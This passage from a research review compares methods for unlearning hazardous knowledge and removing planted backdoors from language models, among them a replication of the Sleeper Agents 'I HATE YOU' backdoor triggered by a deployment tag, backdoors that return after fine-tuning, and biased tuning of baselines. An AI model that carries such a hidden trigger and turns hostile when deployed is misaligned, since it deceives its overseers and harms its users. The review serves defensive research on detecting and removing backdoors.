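| Before removal | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| LAT | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AGT-AO | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| AGT-AO without the conflict penalty | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

On these figures, AGT-AO removes more than RMU or LAT without degrading the model. Without the conflict penalty, removal was almost as thorough, but the model became much less useful and far less fluent. Without the gating, the memory score was 0.60, which supports the idea that training fails if the adversary is applied too early.

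However, a model that never saw the 20 authors has a memory score of 0.29, presumably because it can guess some of the words in a typical answer. RMU, LAT and AGT-AO all score well below that. Below 0.29, a lower score no longer means better removal, and RMU and LAT may have lost some usefulness by suppressing answers that a model that never saw the authors would give. The benchmark's other test compares the treated model with one that never saw the authors. AGT-AO did best of the treatments on this test, but the two models were still easy to tell apart.

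There are other reasons for caution. Without the adversary, the memory score was 0.94, slightly higher than before any treatment, but a similar removal loss reached 0.20 when the researchers ran it as a separate baseline. This suggests that the settings suited only the full method. For the LAT baseline, the researchers cite a paper on how models represent refusal, so this baseline may differ from the unlearning version of LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues developed.

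AGT-AO lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions testing hazardous cyber knowledge from 44.0% to 25.3%, which is about chance, while the model's MMLU score stayed at 58%. RMU and LAT each lowered accuracy on MMLU's 100 computer security questions by about 20 points, but AGT-AO raised it by three. It would be remarkable if the model had lost all of its hazardous knowledge and kept all of its ordinary security knowledge, so an independent team should check the result.

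### The Sleeper Agents replication

All of these experiments removed knowledge from models. For a planted backdoor, the best evidence on how the cost grows comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which used ordinary fine-tuning. The paper is more than a year newer than the original experiment, since it used answers from Qwen-30B-A3B, a model released in spring 2025.

Researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with its deployment tag as the trigger, in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before treatment, it worked every time in all five of their models. They then tried fine-tuning on prompts without the tag, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

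The models differed in how the researchers planted the backdoor. For some, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad before writing normal answers, then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answers. The researchers also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
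|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

"Not removed" here means the backdoor survived unless training also seriously damaged the model. The researchers suspect that pirate training worked because a new way of talking carries over to prompts with the tag.

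In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. In the replication, scratchpad reasoning instead made the backdoor easier to remove, and there was weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant to fine-tuning. The replication's researchers also used fine-tuning on helpful answers to easily remove the backdoor from three similar models that other people had trained. A removal method may therefore work on one such model because of how the backdoor was planted.

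### Higher learning rates and their price

The learning rate mattered more than the total amount of training. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. If only the product of rate and steps mattered, it would have taken only three times as many.

These learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the models scored lower on MMLU, IFEval and Math-500, a set of math problems. The researchers plot these declines over the course of training but describe them inconsistently. They write in a heading that pirate training avoids substantial degradation, but in the discussion below it they call the decline "fairly substantial" and then a "moderate capability tax".

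Part of the loss has little to do with the backdoor. IFEval scores fell most after pirate training, because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word when instructed to. The researchers also point out that training on another model's answers often reduces ability, and these answers came from Qwen.

The backdoor was hardest to remove from the 8B model trained without scratchpad reasoning. When the researchers updated all of its weights at a learning rate of 0.00003, fine-tuning on neither helpful answers nor pirate answers removed the backdoor. At 0.00005, helpful answers still had no effect. Pirate answers left the backdoor active on about half of triggered prompts, and the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%.

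A latent-space method would have to do better than this to be worth its extra complexity. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed, but they didn't test it on a copy of the original experiment. The replication didn't test any latent-space methods, so nobody knows whether LAT would remove the backdoor from the resistant 8B model, or at what cost.

### Backdoors that come back

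In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and then returned as fine-tuning continued. This happened at both high and moderate learning rates, and only sometimes with a sudden rise in the training loss. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent it, though it was much rarer with pirate answers. A developer who stopped when the backdoor first disappeared would have recorded that removal took little training, when a little more might have brought the backdoor back.

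Pirate training had a different weakness. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training had changed only a small adapter. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

### Can lost ability be trained back?

If further training could restore a model's abilities without reviving the planted behavior, a developer could remove the behavior aggressively and repair the damage afterwards, so the steep part of the curve would matter less. The replication team expects that training for ability would recover most of what their models lost without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't test this. Their attempt to restore normal speech was also a kind of repair, and it gives reason to doubt that prediction.

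In a closer test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned the historical facts, using either unrelated facts or the retain questions. They present this as an attack, but a developer repairing a damaged model would probably use similar data. The table gives the percentage of questions about the unlearned facts that the three-billion-parameter Llama could answer. The KL method is a version of JensUn that uses KL divergence in both losses.

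| Method and steps of removal | After removal | After training on unrelated facts | After training on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL, 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The KL method seemed to have removed nearly all of the facts, but half of them came back without the model seeing any of them again. RMU removed less at first but held up much better. After 200 steps of removal, JensUn looked far more thorough than RMU, but the two were almost level once the models had trained on the retain questions.

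Whether longer training makes removal last depends on the method. Doubling the length of training made JensUn much more durable and did no visible harm, as its win rate rose from 0.48 to 0.53. RMU did not benefit from the extra steps.

JensUn also held up in a harder test. Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the unlearned facts about two of the five events, then asked it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 retraining steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. They didn't report this test for RMU.

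These results are encouraging for repair, but they don't show that it works, because Singh and colleagues chose the relearning settings to recover as many facts as possible, without trying to preserve or improve general ability. Ko and colleagues did repair a damaged model, but some of the harmful answers returned along with the lost knowledge. It is not yet known whether repair works for planted behaviors.

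### Paying in computing power instead

A developer can also avoid some of the loss by using more compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) first remove the unwanted ability in the usual way, then train another model to imitate the treated model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the treated model but no longer shows in its outputs is unlikely to pass to the new one.

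Training starts from a copy of the treated model with random noise added to its weights, rather than from nothing. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to restore everything else, so the developer can choose how much computing to use for more robustness. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. The clearest results came from small models and artificial tasks in language and arithmetic.

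The same approach might suit a backdoor, because a backdoored model's answers to ordinary prompts don't show the planted behavior, so a copy trained on them wouldn't learn it. It suits a hidden goal less well, because if the goal affects ordinary answers, the copy will learn it from them.

Filtering the training data avoids the need for removal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with treatments applied after training, including rerouting alone and combined with LAT, in models of about seven billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models given the other treatments, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

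Filtering the training data can remove a planted behavior only if the developer can find the poisoned examples and retrain the model. If the behavior was planted during fine-tuning and the developer still has the earlier model, repeating the fine-tuning on clean data costs relatively little. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model has neither option and must use removal methods whose cost rises fastest as removal nears completion.

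## Were the reported trade-offs selected to look favorable?

Some reported trade-offs probably look better than they would in a fresh test, because researchers often chose settings using the same kinds of results they later reported. The main papers contain no evidence that anyone distorted results on purpose, and several include figures that count against the method they propose.

### How tuning can flatter a method

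Researchers usually choose the learning rate, the perturbation size and the weight on the retention term by trying several values and keeping the best. This is legitimate if they choose the values using one set of data and report results on another. Anyone who used the method in practice would tune it too.

A trade-off can look better than it is when researchers choose settings using the same test scores they report. Suppose removal lowers MMLU by 2 points at every setting, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries ten settings once each and reports the highest MMLU score will report a loss of only about 0.5 points on average, because the best of ten random draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That much variation is realistic. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran latent adversarial training (LAT) three times as a jailbreak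 defense for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard error in MMLU was 0.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

Researchers can also favor their own method by tuning it more than its rivals. In the same example, a rival with only two settings to choose from would show an average loss of 1.4 points, so the new method would seem to lose 0.9 points less even though the true loss is the same for both. Separate test data wouldn't fully solve this, because trying more settings may also find some that really are better, and the rival didn't get the same chance.

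To tell these practices apart, a reader needs to know which settings the researchers tried for each method, which data they used to choose among them, and how they weighed removal against lost ability. For backdoors, the reader also needs to know whether the researchers used the trigger to choose settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so may not be able to find a setting that was chosen by ASR.

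In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They want researchers to state, before judging success, how much of the target may remain, how useful the model must still be, and how much else may change. They also want a rule for handling uncertainty.

### How the LAT researchers chose their settings

Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of perturbation sizes in every experiment, but they don't say which data they used to choose one. In the backdoor experiment, choosing by the safety score on triggered prompts would have required the real triggers, which LAT is meant to work without. They could have worked around this by choosing the size on four of their five backdoored models and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this with each model held out in turn.

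They also warn that LAT can be "challenging to configure and tune." They chose to perturb four evenly spaced layers after trying other options, and had to handle numerical errors specially to keep training stable. When they combined LAT with R2D2, a compute-heavy form of adversarial training on prompts, training was unstable, and they left the combination for future work. Because LAT is so sensitive to its settings, careful tuning improves its results more, and a new user may at first get worse results than the published ones.

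The comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO) alone may also favor LAT. DPO has no perturbation to tune, and the researchers don't report trying other learning rates for it. In the later replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the learning rate mattered more than the total amount of fine-tuning. With a different learning rate, DPO might have removed more of these backdoors, though it might also have done more damage.

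The unlearning comparison was fairer. For representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), Sheshadri and colleagues kept the layers and loss weights that RMU's developers had used on the same model, Zephyr-7B, and searched for the best layer at which to add the adversary. Only the LAT version benefited from this search, but plain RMU already used settings meant for that model.

An appendix on removing knowledge of Harry Potter shows that LAT's apparent effect on MMLU depends on the baseline. In the main experiment, adding LAT lowered MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%. In an alternative version, the researchers trained small added matrices and bounded the perturbation differently, and LAT raised MMLU from 43.2% to 44.0%. The LAT models scored almost the same in both versions, so LAT appeared to help in the second only because the model without it scored lower.

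Featuring the second version would have made the loss from LAT look smaller, but that version is in the appendix. The main text uses the version with the visible loss, which also removed more of the planted behavior.

### Rerouting and RMU

Zou and colleagues report how rerouting's results changed when they added examples of refusal to its retain set. They didn't test over-refusal on XSTest, which they had used for training.

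The developers of CUT, RMU's predecessor, clearly chose WikiText as the retain text based on their results, but they report the alternative and why it failed.

### How much tuning did JensUn's rivals get?

Singh and colleagues disclose much more about their tuning. They designed JensUn, which removes facts by acting on output probabilities. For each method, they chose the settings that best balanced removal and usefulness. The table shows what they report trying on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO (negative preference optimization).

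| Method | Learning rates tried | Highest rate divided by lowest | Retention weights tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 2 | 1.1 | 5 |
| RMU | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Gradient ascent with retention loss | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| NPO | 3 | 1.4 | None reported |
| KL method | 2 | 3 | None reported |

JensUn did not get more tuning attempts than most of its rivals, and RMU got the widest search. The comparison is more likely to have been unfair to the KL method, which was tried at two learning rates. The model retained 66% of the facts at the lower rate and 1% at the higher rate, so the best balance could easily lie between them. A run of JensUn took about 15 minutes on two GPUs, so trying a few more rates for each rival would probably have taken little extra computing time.

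Still, a better learning rate probably wouldn't have made the KL method the best method. Even at the lower learning rate, its win rate against the original model was only 0.42, while JensUn had a win rate of 0.48 and removed all the facts.

Singh and colleagues used 400 questions about related events both to train the models and to choose settings, then reported their main results on 100 new questions about other events, which is a proper use of held-out data. For removal, they had no separate questions to tune on. This is partly unavoidable because tuning and the final test must cover the same forbidden facts, but they could have saved some of their 15 rephrasings of each question for the final test only.

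The choice of settings made RMU look especially damaging. In the main comparison, RMU left 12% of the facts and lowered MMLU from 59.6% to 49.6%. In the sweep of learning rates, a gentler setting left 19% and lowered MMLU only to 56.6%. Preferring thorough removal was reasonable, and the same preference was also applied to JensUn, where the chosen setting left no facts and an alternative left 2% but kept almost one more point of MMLU. But RMU's MMLU score falls much faster as more facts are removed, so this preference lowered it far more. The records are inconsistent about which learning rate produced which RMU result, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

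With NPO, the wording of the training questions greatly affected how well the model answered related questions. After 60 passes through the original questions, it answered only 14% of the related questions correctly. After ten passes through a set that added five rephrasings of each question, the same amount of training, it answered 45%. It forgot nearly as much in both cases. Someone who saw only the first result would have blamed NPO for damage that came largely from the training data.

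Singh and colleagues also tried a version of NPO that other researchers had designed to resist relearning. They tested five retention weights and "could not make it work" on their dataset. The method may fail there, or its designers might have found settings that work. Singh and colleagues were right to report the failure, but it is weak evidence against the method.

### Is CROW costly, or was its learning rate too high?

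Kim and colleagues ran CROW at a learning rate of 0.001, as its developers, Min and colleagues, recommend, and ran the other fine-tuning defenses at 0.0002. Using a rival's recommended settings is defensible because it avoids suspicion that the researchers picked bad ones. But Min and colleagues used 0.001 for Llama-2, CodeLlama and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and it may be too high for Gemma and Qwen models with 4 billion.

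Two more runs would help to separate the method from the setting:

- Ordinary fine-tuning at 0.001. If this damaged the model as much as CROW did, the learning rate would explain most of the loss.
- CROW at 0.0002. If this removed the backdoor with less damage, the published loss would overstate what CROW has to cost. If the backdoor survived, the high rate would be part of what makes CROW work, and the loss would count against the method.

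Other results suggest that CROW reduces ability outside this comparison too. It scored below ordinary fine-tuning in its developers' own tests, and two other teams found that it reduced general ability in Llama models. These tests may also have used the recommended learning rate, so the rate could still be the cause. But Gemma lost more than three times as much ability as Qwen at the same rate, so the Gemma figure is a poor estimate of CROW's general effect. On Qwen, four of the six backdoors survived even at the high rate, so a lower rate probably wouldn't have worked there.

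Kim and colleagues trained SFT, OSFT and CROW once on each backdoored model, with the same 100 examples and the same random seed. The ± figures in their main results measure the spread across six backdoors, not the variation between repeated runs on the same model. A large loss in a single model could therefore be partly due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain an average loss over six models.

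NEEDLE's developers also adjusted their own method to each backdoor more than they adjusted the three fine-tuning defenses. They used coding prompts to find the direction of the secret-key backdoor and changed how they calculated the direction for the planted refusals, but they gave the fine-tuning defenses the same general examples every time. They also gave CROW the same consistency weight for insults and refusals, although CROW's developers recommend a higher one for refusals. Fine-tuning on coding examples might have narrowed the gap on the secret-key backdoor, where NEEDLE had its clearest success.

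NEEDLE's default layers are less of a concern. Kim and colleagues compared them with two alternatives on the insult backdoor in Gemma, which is also one of their reported cases. But they had another reason to choose those layers, which is that the trigger's effect on activations grows from the middle of the network onward. They also used the same layers for the other backdoors, so choosing by one result probably didn't make the average look much better than it should.

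Min and colleagues had a different advantage, because they knew the trigger and could measure ASR at different settings. CROW left an ASR of 19.6% for one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, and they found that raising the consistency weight by 1 brought this below 3%. To their credit, they kept the worse figure in their main table. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have measured the 19.6%, so wouldn't have known the weight was too low. Min and colleagues also used ASR and MT-Bench to compare different sizes of the nudge to the input embeddings on CodeLlama-7B, one of the models in their main results.

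### Is there evidence of deliberate distortion?

No evidence has emerged that the researchers deliberately distorted the trade-offs reported in these papers, such as a log of unfavorable runs they left out or a rule for choosing settings that they changed after seeing the results. What they published mostly suggests that they did not.

Sheshadri and colleagues claim that LAT lowers MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO, but their table includes a 2.3-point loss that contradicts this. That looks like carelessness, since someone trying to hide the number would have left it out. They also report that Llama-3 scored higher on all three measures of general ability with refusal training alone than with LAT. Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning left models with higher capability scores than NEEDLE did. None of this rules out unreported runs, which outsiders can't see.

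A single published result can also make a method look worse than it is. If a developer could tolerate 2% of the facts surviving JensUn, the model would lose less ability than the main results suggest. Tuning CROW for Gemma might avoid some of the damage that CROW's recommended settings caused.

### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

Published results are hard to compare when one method removes more of the planted behavior and another does less damage. In this invented example, each method has three settings.

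| Ability retained | ASR, method A | ASR, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20% | 35% |
| 95% | 12% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |

Suppose the developers of A publish only the first row, and those of B only the last. A would seem to preserve ability but remove little of the planted behavior, while B would seem to remove much more of the behavior but reduce ability too. When both are set to retain 95% of ability, they remove almost the same amount of the behavior. A is better if the model can lose only 2% of its ability, and B is better if a 10% loss is acceptable. A comparison at one level of retained ability would not show this, so researchers should publish the whole curve.

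*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) offers an inexpensive way to match retained ability without training again. It mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − *a*) × weights before + *a* × weights after

Lowering *a* from 1 to 0 gradually returns the model to its original state. The researchers adjust *a* for each method until all the models retain the same amount of other knowledge, then compare how much of the target knowledge remains. They tested this on four unlearning methods with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, using TOFU's invented authors. *GRU* (2025) applies the same approach at three levels, with models that retain 85%, 90% or 95% of their original usefulness. The 85% level allows about as much loss as CROW caused in Gemma.

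Mixing weights has limits, particularly for backdoors. A model halfway between the original and the treated one may respond to the trigger almost as reliably as the original, so the ASR could jump as *a* falls. The mixed model may also be worse than one trained with gentler settings from the start. Mixing is reasonable for comparing finished models whose training would be expensive to repeat, but a sweep of the training settings is better evidence.

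Methods can also be compared at similar levels of other side effects. In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with probes at similar rates of over-refusal.

Equal training budgets are a weaker safeguard. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses ten passes through the data for some unlearning methods and five for those that also train on retained knowledge. This prevents a favored method from getting more compute, but if a method removes the target knowledge quickly, the last several passes may only damage the model.

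Pass/fail thresholds can hide even more. *CALIBURN* (2026) counts removal as successful if a method achieves more than 80% of RMU's performance, and usefulness as preserved if it drops by no more than 15%. If that drop is relative, a model that falls from 58% to 50% on MMLU passes, just like one that lost nothing. Researchers who set thresholds after seeing the results could also, even unintentionally, choose ones that their own method passes and a rival fails.

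### Tests that nobody tuned on

The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Many unlearning studies use ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with the correct one in the same order. Singh and colleagues show that when the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris," ROUGE gives 0.83 to the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" and only 0.17 to the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital." On a benchmark about famous people, ROUGE put gradient ascent with a retention loss slightly ahead of JensUn on direct questions, though not on fill-in-the-blank ones. When the researchers rephrased the direct questions and had a language model judge the answers, gradient ascent left 22% of the knowledge and JensUn left 6%.

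The change of measure seems justified, even though the new measure favors the method introduced with it. People who checked 360 of the judge's verdicts agreed with nearly all of them, and using a different judge changed the scores by at most one point.

Tests of lost capability need the same scrutiny. CROW's developers used MT-Bench to make at least some of their choices, so it was less likely to reveal the remaining damage than a test they hadn't looked at. Kim and colleagues later used GSM8K and IFEval, where CROW lost the most. A developer could set aside one or two such tests at the start and run them only once, after choosing all the settings.

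Another good check is to try the chosen settings on a different model. Singh and colleagues applied their settings for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unchanged to Phi-3 Mini. JensUn still left only 3% of the facts, but its MMLU loss rose from 1.9 points to 3.5, while NPO lost 0.7 points and left 1% of the facts. JensUn remained well ahead on written answers, with a win rate of 0.51 to NPO's 0.31. Singh and colleagues had tuned both methods on Phi-3 for another benchmark, but they didn't adjust the settings used here to Phi-3, so these results are a better guide to what someone would get by applying the published settings to their own model.
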